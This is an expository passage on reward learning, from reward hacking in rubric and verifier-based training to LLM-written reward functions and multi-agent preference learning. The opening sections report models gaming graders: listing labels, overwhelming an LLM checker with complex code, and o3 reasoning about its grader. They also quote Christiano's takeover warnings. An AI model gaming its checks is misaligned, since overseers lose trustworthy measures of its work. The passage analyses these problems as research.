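*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two such graders on medical and scientific questions. The weaker one agreed with a panel of reference models on 76% to 82% of decisions, and the stronger one on 92%. With the weaker grader, the reward rose sharply during training, but the panel's scores rose much less and then levelled off. The stronger grader reduced this problem but did not eliminate it.

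### Written checks can be gamed too

Grading without a language model still leaves loopholes. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives the example of code that passes the available tests but fails on inputs the tests leave out. In another task, models asked to infer a general rule from labelled examples often just listed each example's label. For instance, a program that returns "even" for 2, 4 and 8 because those numbers are on its list would pass a test on the same three numbers but fail on 10.

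Some checkers contain bugs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes checkers that run only the tests available to the model, or that accept a program's printed output as evidence that the program works. It recommends testing the checker with deliberately bad answers before training starts, when bugs are easier to fix.

During training for *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, the agent learned to exploit a checker that used a language model for some of its decisions. The agent inserted increasingly complex code into its outputs, which overwhelmed the grading model and made it accept wrong results. Adding a style check stopped this.

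Checking a model's answer, even perfectly, doesn't show how the model reached it. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tested this in a setting where the researchers could determine exactly why a decision was right. A checker given only the decision ranked unfaithful explanations above faithful ones 50.4% of the time, no better than chance. The rules behind a check can also become outdated. Omitting a single rule gave the wrong decision in about 10% of the 124,416 possible cases.

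Researchers disagree about how much harm such errors do. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two bodies of evidence. In one, RLVR tolerates errors in up to 20% of the checks, and any hacking comes from the original model. In the other, training amplifies even a trace of hacking, and systematic errors slow learning or make it collapse. These findings may be compatible, because random errors tend to cancel out, whereas a consistent error gives the model something to learn, as it did for the simulated robots.

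Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on Atari, gave a much broader warning in lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that he and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, described RLHF as a temporary fix because it rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and said that models are learning to game the grading. Christiano saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as calling the risk "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he expects better graders and fixes for reward hacks to help for the next few generations of models, but doubts that any single current method is likely to be enough to control superintelligence.

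The concern about scores applies to written rewards as well as learned ones. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) argues that working out what the grader rewards is a reliable way to earn reward under almost any reward function, so a model may learn to do this in general. It cites earlier work in which OpenAI's o3 model reasoned about its grader increasingly often as training went on. This and the examples above support Christiano's description of what training encourages, but they don't show how likely a takeover is, which depends on many other assumptions.

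### Language models that write reward code

Language models can also write reward functions for other agents. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, automated the usual trial and error of reward design with GPT-4:

1. **Describe the task.** GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward function. The code shows which variables a reward can use, such as the position of a robot's fingertips.
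2. **Write candidates.** GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions as short programs. Some don't run, but if half of all attempts failed independently, the chance that all 16 would fail is only 1 in 65,536.
3. **Train and score.** A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy with each working reward. A separate measure of success, such as whether the robot completed the task, scores the policies.
4. **Report back.** GPT-4 receives the best reward function and a written summary of how each of its terms changed during training. If a penalty stayed near zero throughout, for example, it probably had no effect.
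5. **Revise.** GPT-4 writes 16 new versions. It can change a number, replace a formula or add a term.

Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, each with five rounds. When they left the details of the individual terms out of the report, the average score on one set of tasks fell by 28.6%.

They tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, and compared its reward functions with those written by the researchers who had designed the tasks. They report that Eureka's rewards outperformed the human ones on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, since the detailed results show Eureka equalling or beating the human rewards on 24 of the 29 tasks (all nine in one set and 15 of 20 in the other). They also used a reward from Eureka, combined with training in stages, to teach a simulated hand to spin a pen.

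Eureka could try up to 400 reward functions per task, and it selected among them using the same learning algorithm as the final test. A reward tuned this way may work less well with another algorithm, as Booth and colleagues found for rewards tuned by people. However, Ma and colleagues used algorithm settings that others had chosen to suit the human-written rewards, which gave those rewards an advantage.

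The more important limitation is that Eureka needs a measure of success before it starts. It can do reward shaping, turning a measure that is too sparse to learn from into a helpful reward, but it can't discover a goal that nobody has specified.

Ma and colleagues partly addressed this by letting a person write the feedback. In one test, a person watched a simulated humanoid run and described what to improve. The resulting humanoid ran a little more slowly but more steadily. A large majority of 20 people who compared videos preferred it to the one from the automatic search, so the original measure had evidently left out something people cared about.

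The same loop can produce rewards for language models. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one language model to write and refine reward functions for training another model to reason, then combines the best functions.

### Letting people choose among generated rewards

Preferences can also replace the measure of success. In REvolve, a method from 2025, a language model writes candidate reward functions, and people compare the behaviour of the policies trained on them. The next round starts from the preferred reward functions. A method for the racing game Gran Turismo has a vision-language model make the comparisons and then collects human feedback on the selected policy. In Text2Reward, a person criticises the behaviour in words, and the language model revises the reward code.

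This method needs few comparisons, because the judge chooses among a handful of finished policies. Ranking eight of them requires at most 28 comparisons, while the Atari agents needed thousands. The reward is also a program that a designer can read and correct. But the system has to train a new policy for every candidate reward, and the judge can only choose among rewards that the language model wrote.

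In October 2026, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared six methods of this general kind on four sets of simulated robot tasks, with equal amounts of training. REvolve did best overall, and the other five performed similarly. However, this version of REvolve selected rewards by the benchmark score instead of by human preferences, so the result doesn't show how well people choose rewards.

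The study also tested 30 individual design choices, and only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of each policy that earned the most reward during training;
- summarising the feedback for the language model;
- selecting rewards by task success;
- letting the language model see its last four exchanges.

A few simple changes to an existing method produced two new methods that beat all six. One of them, ERA-U, used a vision-language model's ratings of how well the robots had completed the task instead of the benchmark score.

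High scores did not always mean good behaviour. Two of the researchers rated videos of the trained robots for whether they completed the task and whether they did it naturally. On a set of humanoid tasks, 9 of the 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two simple programs that earned similar rewards by hopping backwards or rocking in place, so the benchmark's reward was at fault. In an itch-scratching task, one robot scored well while pressing on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, about the weight of 300 kg. That policy did poorly on a separate reward designed to reflect human preferences.

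Someone watching the robot might have missed this, because force is hard to see in a video. The two raters' judgements of completion matched the benchmark closely on simple robot-arm tasks (a correlation of 0.78), but only weakly on the assistive tasks (0.36) and the humanoid tasks (0.26). The raters also agreed with each other less about naturalness (0.54) than about completion (0.83). These figures are rough because there were only two raters, both of them authors, but the videos clearly show robots hopping and flailing.

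### Which tasks suit which reward

A written check is the best choice when a program can verify the result and the agent's method hardly matters. A maths problem with a known answer fits well, provided the model can solve it at least occasionally before training. Code fits less well, because tests cover only some of the possible inputs.

Preferences are better when people can recognise a good result but can't define it, as with a summary, advice or a backflip. When training on preferences, optimisation has to stop early, or people have to keep comparing new behaviour. A general-purpose assistant handles both these tasks and ones that written checks can score, so it makes sense to use written checks for most of the training and preferences more sparingly, as DeepSeek did.

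Generated reward code is most useful for simulated robots when success is easy to measure but too rare to learn from, and training hundreds of policies is practical. If the way the robot moves also matters, people should help choose among the policies, using measurements of force and speed as well as videos.

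## Cooperative cooking and other games: the data that several agents need

In the cases so far, the learner had one policy to improve. Even the two robots that Akrour and colleagues trained to explore an arena ran copies of the same policy, so the judge could rank it as a whole. When agents have separate policies and interests, as with cars from rival manufacturers, the learner's goal is harder to define because the best policy for each agent depends on what the others do.

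*Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang et al., 2024) defines the task as finding a Nash equilibrium from a fixed set of comparisons. In this setting, known as offline learning, the learner can't try out new behaviour or ask the judge more questions.

### An answer for every agent

Each comparison involves two trajectories of the whole group and has one preference label per agent. When two cars meet at a junction, for example, the first trajectory may be better for car 1 and worse for car 2. The Bradley–Terry model applies to each agent separately, using the two trajectories' returns under that agent's reward function.

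To measure how far a set of policies π is from equilibrium, researchers use the Nash gap:

$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = \sum_i \left[\max_{\pi_i'} V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi)\right]$$

V_i is agent i's expected return, and π₋ᵢ stands for the policies of the other agents. The bracket is the most that agent i could gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. At a Nash equilibrium no agent can gain this way, so the gap is 0.

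A gap of 0 means that the policies are stable, but stable policies can still be bad. For example, if one cook can reach only the onions and the other only the stove, it is an equilibrium for both to stand still. They make no soup, but neither can change that alone.

### Two games with the same data

Zhang and colleagues use a small example to show why learning an equilibrium takes more data than learning a single agent's policy. Two players each choose A or B once. The dataset contains only rounds in which both chose the same action.

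| Player 1, player 2 | Payoffs in game 1 | Payoffs in game 2 | In the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | Yes |
| A, B | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | No |
| B, A | 0, 2 | 2, 0 | No |
| B, B | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | Yes |

In game 1, a player who switches from A to B while the other stays with A lowers their own payoff from 1 to 0, so (A, A) is an equilibrium. (B, B) is not an equilibrium because a player who switches to A raises their payoff from 1 to 2. In game 2 the roles of A and B are reversed, so only (B, B) is an equilibrium.

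The learner can't tell from the dataset which game it is in. Both players are indifferent between (A, A) and (B, B) in either game, so their answers split evenly however many comparisons there are. Randomising doesn't help much. Suppose the learner has player 1 choose A with probability p and player 2 choose A with probability q. In game 1, the payoff from A is always 1 higher than from B, so the gap is (1 − p) + (1 − q). In game 2, the gap is p + q. The two gaps add up to 2 for any p and q, so the gap is at least 1 in at least one of the games.

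### Why one agent can play safe

A single agent with incomplete data is in a better position. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a cautious learner can do about as well as any policy that the data cover, given enough comparisons. Their algorithm collects all the reward functions that explain the judge's answers nearly as well as the best-fitting one, and then chooses the policy

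$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{r}\ \left[J(\pi; r) - J(\mu_{\text{ref}}; r)\right]$$

where J is the expected return under reward function r, and μ_ref is a reference policy, usually one that produced some of the data. The algorithm therefore judges each policy by the least favourable of the plausible reward functions.

Suppose an agent can choose A, B or C, and the data compare only A and B. The judge prefers A 88% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 2. C might be 10 points better than B or 10 points worse. Comparisons determine only differences in reward, so the algorithm subtracts the value of B from each score. In the worst case, A then scores 2 and C scores −10, so the agent chooses A. If C was actually better, the agent has missed an opportunity, but it has still done as well as the best action in the data.

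In a game, players may still want to use an untried action that the learner ignores. If the learner recommends (B, B) in game 1, either player can still gain a point by switching to A. A cautious estimate of what the players would get at (B, B) doesn't show what one of them could get by leaving it.

### Covering the deviations

The learner therefore needs to know what happens when one agent deviates from the equilibrium while the others stick to it. A dataset that includes the equilibrium and all such deviations has *unilateral coverage*. Zhang and colleagues prove that covering the equilibrium alone is not enough, and they derive an upper bound on the amount of data needed when the deviations are covered too.

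The reason for this requirement lies in games rather than in preferences. Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, had already found it for two players with exactly opposite interests, in a setting where the learner sees numerical rewards. In one of their examples, player 1 wants a high payoff and player 2 wants a low one:

| | Player 2 chooses b₁ | Player 2 chooses b₂ |
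|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses a₁ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Player 1 chooses a₂ | 0 or 1 (not in the data) | 0.75 |

The only equilibrium is (a₁, b₁) if the missing payoff is 0 and (a₂, b₂) if it is 1. The learner knows the other three payoffs exactly, but no algorithm can guarantee a gap below 0.25 with any amount of such data. Cui and Du also gave an algorithm that finds the equilibrium under unilateral coverage, so the condition is necessary and sufficient for these games. Zhong, Xiong and colleagues reached a similar result at about the same time in *Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration* (2022), for games with too many states to list.

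"Necessary" here means that no weaker condition works for every game, though a particular game may need less. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) gives a more flexible guarantee for training a language model, which it treats as a game between two policies that compete to write the reply a judge prefers. If the data cover the strongest opponent badly, the guarantee can rely on a slightly weaker opponent that they cover well, but this adds some error.

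Unilateral coverage still requires data on far fewer outcomes than full coverage does. With ten agents and five actions each, a single round has 5¹⁰ possible outcomes, almost ten million. One equilibrium in which no agent randomises, together with every departure from it by a single agent, accounts for only 1 + 10 × 4 = 41 of them. But until the equilibrium is known, the people collecting the data can't tell which 41 they need.

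A learner with the right data can use them by being pessimistic about some values and optimistic about others. In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) estimate the lowest plausible value of following a set of policies and the highest plausible value of deviating from it, and look for the policies with the smallest gap between the two. In game 1, suppose the learner knows the payoffs of the outcomes in its data and that all payoffs lie between 0 and 2. With only (A, A) and (B, B) in the data, a deviation from either might yield 2 instead of 1, so both have an estimated gap of 2. Once the data include (A, B) and (B, A), the estimated gap for (A, A) falls to 0 because deviating yields nothing, while the gap for (B, B) stays at 2.

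Copying experts who already play an equilibrium is an alternative, but it also takes a lot of data. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) uses variants of matching pennies, a game whose equilibrium is for both players to randomise, to show that the number of expert examples needed to learn an equilibrium to within ε grows at least as fast as 1/ε². At that rate, reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 would take a hundred times as many examples.

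### What whole-trajectory comparisons add

Preferences do make it harder to identify the best behavior, even for a single agent. Suppose the agent chooses X or Y in the morning and again in the afternoon, the data contain only the days XY and YX, and the judge finds them equally good. If X is worth 1 and Y is worth 0 each time, the best day is XX. If those values are reversed, XY and YX are still equally good, but the best day is YY.

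If the agent saw a reward after every choice, these two days would be enough, because together they include all four choices. Comparing whole days gives information only about their totals. Zhan and colleagues proved that offline PbRL therefore needs stronger coverage. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that the data cover the best policy's complete trajectories, whereas ordinary offline learning needs only the policy's individual steps to be covered. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), also single-agent theory, adapts a cautious learning algorithm to comparisons of whole trajectories by changing only the reward model's loss.

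With several agents, Nika and colleagues need both data that cover the game's transitions and, separately, data in which the compared trajectories differ in enough ways to reveal each agent's rewards.

### Cooks and predators

Zhang and colleagues tested how much coverage matters in simulated games, with a program answering the comparisons. They fitted a reward model to the answers, then trained the agents on it with an algorithm that splits the team's value among its members. They added two things to the usual method.

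One addition smooths the reward model over time with a loss term that penalises the squared difference between the rewards of neighbouring steps. Suppose a three-step trajectory should have a return of 6. Rewards of 6, 0 and 0 predict the same choices as rewards of 2, 2 and 2, but the squared differences add up to 36 for the first and 0 for the second. Evenly spread rewards give the agents something to learn from at every step.

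The other addition penalises behaviour that is unlikely under the dataset, much like the penalty that keeps a language model close to its starting point.

The clearest results came from Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and have to prepare and serve soup together. The reward model and the agents learned from four datasets:

| Data | Average return |
|---|---|
| Expert play only | 3.4 |
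| Expert play and random play | 35.3 |
| One-agent deviations included | 221.8 |
| Most varied data | 238.9 |

A delivered soup earns 20 points in the standard version of the game, so the best result corresponds to about twelve soups and the worst to almost none.

Without the penalty, the return in Overcooked fell to 0, although a similar penalty had not helped Tien and colleagues' robots. Smoothing made no visible difference in Overcooked, where the agents still earned 240 without it. This is perhaps unsurprising, since points in the game come in bursts, when a soup is served.

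Varied data helped less in Tag, where several predators chase a faster prey, than in Overcooked. This may be because cooking needs closer coordination. A cook who blocks the way to the stove can stop all production, but if one predator wanders off, the others can still catch the prey.

### Do the experiments test the theory?

The jump from 35.3 to 221.8 gives only indirect support to the theory's claim that deviations matter, because the theory concerns agents whose interests may conflict, and the two cooks share every point they earn. The predators also work as a team, and Zhang and colleagues fixed the prey's policy, which removed the only opponent from the game.

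When agents share all their rewards, the best joint policy is an equilibrium, because no agent can increase the shared reward by changing only its own policy. One could then treat the team as a single agent that chooses everyone's actions, and by the argument of Zhan and colleagues, data covering that joint policy would be enough for a cautious learner. The problem in the two-game example also disappears if the players pool their payoffs, because the total is 2 in all four outcomes and every choice is equally good.

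If the experts cooked well, expert data should have been enough in principle, and the return of 3.4 reflects a weakness of the practical method. The most likely explanation is that comparisons between two good performances contain little information about what makes a performance good. Tien and colleagues' reward models failed in a similar way when their data left out behaviour that the agents later reached. Random play adds some bad examples, but if both cooks act at random, little happens that is worth comparing. It is much easier to learn which actions matter from data in which one cook makes mistakes beside a competent partner.

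The experiments also measure return, while the theory uses the Nash gap. A high return shows that the team did well, but not whether an agent could gain by changing its policy, which is what the gap measures. The two idle cooks in the divided kitchen would have a return of 0 and a gap of 0. A closer test of the theory would give the agents opposing interests, train them on data with and without the deviations, and measure how much each could gain by changing its policy. People would also have to supply some of the answers, because a simulated judge based on each agent's hidden reward removes the need to decide who should answer for whom.

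The experiments show that recordings of a team at its best are a poor dataset on their own. Anyone collecting comparisons for a team would benefit from adding some recordings in which one member plays badly.

### Corrupted answers and missing payoffs

Nika and colleagues, who call research on this problem "remarkably limited", study an attacker who can inspect the whole dataset and change a fraction ε of it in any way. The resulting error in the Nash gap grows roughly in proportion to ε if the data cover every direction in which behaviour can vary, and with √ε if the data have unilateral coverage. Cutting the corrupted share from 4% to 1% would reduce this part of the guaranteed error to about a quarter with full coverage, but only to a half with unilateral coverage. Both guarantees get worse as the number of agents rises, and they assume that rewards are a linear function of known features.

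They also come from algorithms that are too slow to run on large problems, because finding a Nash equilibrium is intractable in general when the agents' interests are neither identical nor opposite. Nika and colleagues therefore settle for a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, in which a shared random signal may coordinate the agents and none of them can gain on average by deciding in advance to ignore it. For example, two drivers who meet at a narrow bridge could toss a coin to decide who crosses first. Neither would do better by deciding beforehand to always go, because half the time they would meet the other car on the bridge. For this kind of equilibrium, the researchers found a much faster algorithm whose error still grows with √ε.

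In *Online Learning and Equilibrium Computation with Ranking Feedback*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) replace the fixed dataset with repeated play, in which players see only rankings of their possible actions, never payoffs. The researchers ask whether a player can keep its regret small, where regret now means how much more the best single action would have earned over all the rounds.

If each ranking reflects only the latest round, this is impossible in general. Suppose action A beats B by 0.1 in nine rounds out of ten, and B beats A by 1 in the other. B is better overall, by 0.1 over the ten rounds. If A's margin were 0.2, A would be better by 0.8, but error-free rankings would be the same. Occasional ranking errors can reveal the size of a constant difference, but they don't solve this problem, because the other players' changing behaviour can alter the payoffs in every round.

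Learning becomes possible if the rankings reflect each action's average payoff so far, as those of a regular customer with a good memory might, and are random enough to show how large the differences in payoff are. When all the players use the algorithm of Liu and colleagues, their play over time approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. In the simplest version, every ranking covers all of a player's actions, judged against what the others actually did, so it provides the information about deviations that a fixed dataset may lack. The guarantee applies to games that repeat the same situation in every round. In Overcooked the situation changes with every move, so using the algorithm there would require someone to rank all of a cook's possible policies.

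## Robot and game teams: dividing one judgement among several agents

The theory in the last section assumed a separate preference label for every agent. Someone watching a team is more likely to give one label for the whole team, and the algorithm then has to work out which agents deserve the credit.

Suppose three robots play football. In the first match, robots 1 and 2 score while robot 3 stands still in midfield. In the second, robot 3 plays well, but the other two keep losing the ball. The judge prefers the first match. If the team's reward is the sum of the robots' individual rewards, the Bradley–Terry loss raises the reward for everything the robots did in the first match, including standing still. It lowers the reward for everything in the second, including robot 3's good play. Kou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Multi-Agent Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Agent-aware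 Direct Preference Optimization*, call this problem global-local preference inconsistency.

Other matches can correct the mistake if robot 3 stands still in some and plays in others while its teammates do about equally well. Recordings of a team that always plays the same way lack this variety, so the problem is partly due to limited data coverage.

It is also hard to judge a team by watching it, because its members do different jobs. Standing still may be right for a goalkeeper but is a mistake for a midfielder. Mu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference*, give the example of online battle games, in which a judge would have to assess attackers, defenders and supporters together. They expect this to overload people and cause errors.

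### Splitting a team's value

Multi-agent researchers faced a version of this problem before they used preferences, because a team reward doesn't show who earned it either. Their usual answer is value decomposition. During training, the algorithm can use the full state and every agent's actions, but afterwards each agent has to act on its own observations. Value decomposition networks (VDN) therefore give each agent i its own value function Qᵢ, which depends on its observation oᵢ and action aᵢ, and add the results:

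$$Q_{\text{tot}} = \sum_i Q_i(o_i, a_i)$$

Training adjusts the individual values until their sum predicts the team's return. Suppose robot 1 has a value of 3 for passing and 1 for shooting, and robot 2 has 4 for running forward and 2 for waiting. The highest total, 7, comes from a pass and a run, and each robot can find its part by choosing its own highest-valued action. Ten agents with five actions each need only 50 values in a given situation, instead of one for each of almost ten million combinations of actions.

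A related method, QMIX, replaces the sum with a neural network that can combine the values in more complicated ways, as long as

$$\frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0$$

for every agent. Raising one agent's value can then never lower the team's value, so each agent can still choose its own best action. This is what researchers mean by monotonic mixing.

Both methods divide a team reward that someone has already supplied. An algorithm that learns from preferences has to learn the team reward as well as each agent's share of it.

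### Comparing only whole teams

The easiest option for the judge is to compare whole-team behaviour and let the algorithm divide the judgement among the agents. *Decoding Global Preferences* (Zhu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) does this with a reward model called MAPT. It uses transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, to represent how events depend on one another over time and between agents. As Kou and colleagues describe it, MAPT treats a preference as a weighted sum of rewards across agents and time steps, so a pass can count for more if it leads to a goal.

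Zhu and colleagues report substantial improvements on cooperative tasks and a learned reward that closely resembled the one experts had written. Kou and colleagues got worse results with MAPT on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of simulated battles in which each agent controls one unit. They deliberately mixed good and bad agents in the same team, and used the same algorithm to train policies on MAPT's rewards and on the true reward. MAPT's rewards gave the higher average return on only 5 of 24 datasets. On one, the return was 0.5 with MAPT and 13.9 with the true reward. These datasets are unusually hard, so both sets of results could be right.

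Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025), in *O-MAPL*, also use comparisons of whole teams but don't train a separate reward model. They learn the team's value function directly and calculate the reward it implies:

$$r(s,a) = Q_{\text{tot}}(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V_{\text{tot}}(s')\right]$$

Here a is the joint action of all the agents, and V_tot is the value of the next state s′. If Q_tot is 10, V_tot is 8 and γ is 0.9, the implied reward is 10 − 0.9 × 8 = 2.8. The algorithm puts these rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the values to fit the judge's answers. The team values are weighted sums of the agents' individual values, and the algorithm also learns the weights.

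Each agent then learns by copying its actions from the data, with a weight of

$$\exp\left(\frac{Q_{\text{tot}}(s,a)-V_{\text{tot}}(s)}{\beta}\right)$$

With β = 1, a joint action worth 1 point more than the state's value gets a weight of 2.7, and one worth 1 point less gets 0.37. All the agents get the same weight at each moment, so robot 3 would learn to copy its own idleness from moments when its teammates did well, unless the data were varied enough to correct this.

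Bui and colleagues tested O-MAPL on 19 StarCraft tasks, with 2,000 labelled pairs of trajectories for each task. One set of labels came from a rule that marked the trajectory from the better dataset as preferred, such as "expert" over "medium". The other came from GPT-4o, which compared descriptions of the two trajectories. The table shows the percentage of battles won, averaged over the 19 tasks.

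| Method | Labels from the rule | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the preferred trajectories | 25.8 | 29.9 |
| Learn from preferences separately for each agent | 22.8 | 26.6 |
| Fit a reward model, then train the policies | 24.4 | 29.5 |
| Learn team values as a plain sum | 32.5 | 35.6 |
| O-MAPL | 35.1 | 38.5 |

Most of the gain comes from value decomposition. Adding up the agents' values raised the win rate by about 9 or 10 percentage points compared with training each agent separately on the same labels. Using O-MAPL's learned weights instead of a plain sum added about 3 more points. That difference is small compared with the variation in the results, although O-MAPL did better on 16 of the 19 tasks with the rule's labels. Fitting a reward model first was no better than copying the preferred trajectories.

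GPT-4o's labels may have worked better because the rule doesn't depend on what happened in the battle. A good team sometimes plays badly, but the rule would still rank it higher.

O-MAPL also had the highest returns on three tasks in which several agents each control part of one simulated robot. On the one-legged Hopper it scored 1,114, compared with 890 for the next best method. The gains on the other two robots were only about 2%.

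*Preference-Guided Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses value decomposition to learn both a team reward and a reward for each agent. The team reward trains a central network that estimates values, and the individual rewards train the agents' policies.

### Asking about individual agents

The judge can also say which agents played well. *DPM* (Kang, Lee and Yun, 2024) adds comparisons between agents to the usual comparisons between trajectories. In the football example, the judge would prefer the first match and also rank robots 1 and 2 above robot 3 within it. The reward model can then learn to give robot 3 less credit. *DPM* uses language models as the judge and reports significant improvements over other methods in the StarCraft battles.

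This approach requires a lot of answers. Kou and colleagues calculate that DPM needs

$$2T \times \binom{N}{2}$$

comparisons between agents for every pair of segments, where T is the number of time steps and N the number of agents. For ten agents and 50 steps, that is 2 × 50 × 45 = 4,500. A single ranking of ten agents supplies 45 of these, but the judge would still have to produce 100 rankings.

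Mu and colleagues object that such comparisons assume the agents have similar jobs. Two strikers are easy to compare, but it is not obvious whether a striker who scored once contributed more than a goalkeeper who made two saves.

Kou and colleagues avoid this by comparing each agent only with itself. For every pair of segments, the judge says which team did better and then, for each agent, in which segment that agent did better. With ten agents, this takes 11 answers. Their method, AMADPO, uses the answers to give each agent a score ρᵢ, and converts the scores into weights:

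$$\omega_i = \frac{\exp(\rho_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\rho_j/\tau)}$$

τ controls how strongly the weights favour the better agents. If τ is 1 and the robots score 2, 2 and 0 in the preferred match, the weights are 47%, 47% and 6%. The algorithm therefore moves the team's policy towards what robots 1 and 2 did, and largely ignores robot 3.

In the other match, the algorithm has to move the policy away from bad play without discarding robot 3's good play, so it reverses the sign of the scores. If the robots score 0, 0 and 2, the weights are again 47%, 47% and 6%, so the policy moves away mostly from what robots 1 and 2 did. When Kou and colleagues left out the reversal, the average return fell from 9.5 to 6.8 in one battle and from 8.9 to 7.0 in another.

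On 19 of the 24 datasets, AMADPO had a higher average return than a standard algorithm trained on the true team reward, though sometimes by very little. It could do this because its labels contained information that the team reward lacks. A program answered the questions about individual agents by checking whether a poor, medium or good policy had controlled each one, which a person would have to work out by watching.

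Practical applications may need several kinds of feedback. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Human Implicit Preference-Based Policy Fine-tuning*, study swarms of unmanned boats for tasks such as search and rescue, where an expert's intuition is hard to turn into a reward function. They separate feedback on individual boats, on how boats interact, and on the team as a whole.

### One judge for each agent

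In MAGPIE, Mu and colleagues drop the team comparison and give each agent its own judge. For example, robot 3's judge compares two segments and decides in which one robot 3 contributed more to the team's goal. Each judge's answers train a separate reward model. The sum of the models' outputs is the team reward, which QMIX uses to train the policies. As in PEBBLE, the algorithm keeps collecting comparisons during training and recalculates stored rewards when the reward models change.

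| Method | What the judge compares | Answers for two 50-step segments with ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| MAPT, O-MAPL | Whole teams | 1 |
| AMADPO | Whole teams, and each agent with itself | 11 |
| MAGPIE | Each agent with itself | 10, from ten judges |
| DPM | Whole teams, and agents with one another at each step | 4,501 |

MAGPIE's judges never have to compare a striker with a goalkeeper, but adding up the reward models still weighs one player's reward against the other's. Suppose an action earns the striker 2 points and the goalkeeper −1, so the team should take it. If the goalkeeper's learned reward is three times too large, the total is 2 − 3 = −1, and the team learns to avoid the action. Even error-free comparisons can't prevent this, because they don't reveal the scale of a reward. Mu and colleagues' proof for learned rewards assumes that any change of scale is the same for every agent.

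The proofs also make strong assumptions about the judges. Each judge's preferences must be consistent, so a judge who prefers segment 1 to segment 2 and segment 2 to segment 3 must prefer 1 to 3. More importantly, an agent's judge must prefer a segment produced by the agent's new policy exactly when that policy raises the whole team's expected return, so a lucky goal by a bad policy must never mislead the judge. Judging this reliably would require having already solved the credit-assignment problem.

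For segments of limited length, one of the results requires at least

$$H \ge \log_\gamma \frac{\delta(1-\gamma)}{2r_{\max}}$$

steps, where δ is the smallest difference in return between any two segments and r_max is the largest possible reward per step. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.99, and both δ and r_max equal to 1, H is about 530. The experiments used segments of 3 to 20 steps. Mu and colleagues point out that their later theorems set no minimum length, but those theorems still assume that preferences between segments match the team's return.

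MAGPIE worked well in the experiments despite the short segments. Three of the tasks were simple simulations in which agents had to spread out over landmarks, guide a partner by sending signals, or help each other reach targets. The fourth was a mobile-phone production line with one agent running each of its three stages. The main baseline was QMIX trained on the true reward. MAGPIE's learning curves ended at about the same level as QMIX's, or slightly lower on the spreading task. On that task, MAGPIE also kept up with QMIX as the team grew from three agents to six.

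The comparison with other preference-based methods is less convincing. MAGPIE beat MAPT and a standard method with one team reward model, but the experimenters gave those two methods a random team label whenever the agents' judges disagreed. This was meant to simulate an overloaded person. Three independent judges who were equally likely to choose either segment would disagree about three pairs in four. Real judges would presumably agree more often, and a person can often tell which team did better even if one of its members did worse.

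### A stable choice that isn't the best

Under their assumptions, Mu and colleagues prove that if agents take turns switching to any policy their own judge prefers, they end up at a Nash equilibrium. As with the two idle cooks, that can be a poor result for the team. Suppose two robots have to carry a table through one of two doors, and the table shows the reward they share:

| | Robot 2 chooses the wide door | Robot 2 chooses the narrow door |
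|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 chooses the wide door | 10 | 0 |
| Robot 1 chooses the narrow door | 0 | 5 |

If both robots use the narrow door, either would lower the reward from 5 to 0 by switching alone. Both judges therefore correctly reject the change, and the team never reaches 10.

A second theorem covers policies that maximise the sum of the reward models. If that sum matched the true reward, the maximum would be at the wide door, but QMIX would still have to find it. When the robots choose at the same time, neither VDN nor QMIX can represent this game exactly. Robot 1 needs to give the higher value to whichever door robot 2 chooses, but its values can't depend on a choice it hasn't seen. Mu and colleagues prove that their practical algorithm converges, but the proof excludes such games because it assumes that the best team values are a sum of individual values.

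Trial and error may not help either. If robot 2 chooses the wide door with probability p, robot 1 earns an average of 10p from the wide door and 5(1 − p) from the narrow one. Robot 1 gains by switching to the wide door only if p is above one third, which is rarely the case when both robots have learned to use the narrow door and only occasionally try the wide one.

Comparing the two successful outcomes directly would show that the wide door is better. In practice, MAGPIE's judges compare recorded segments, so they could make this comparison only if both robots had happened to try the wide door together.

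### Hand-written design in the judge

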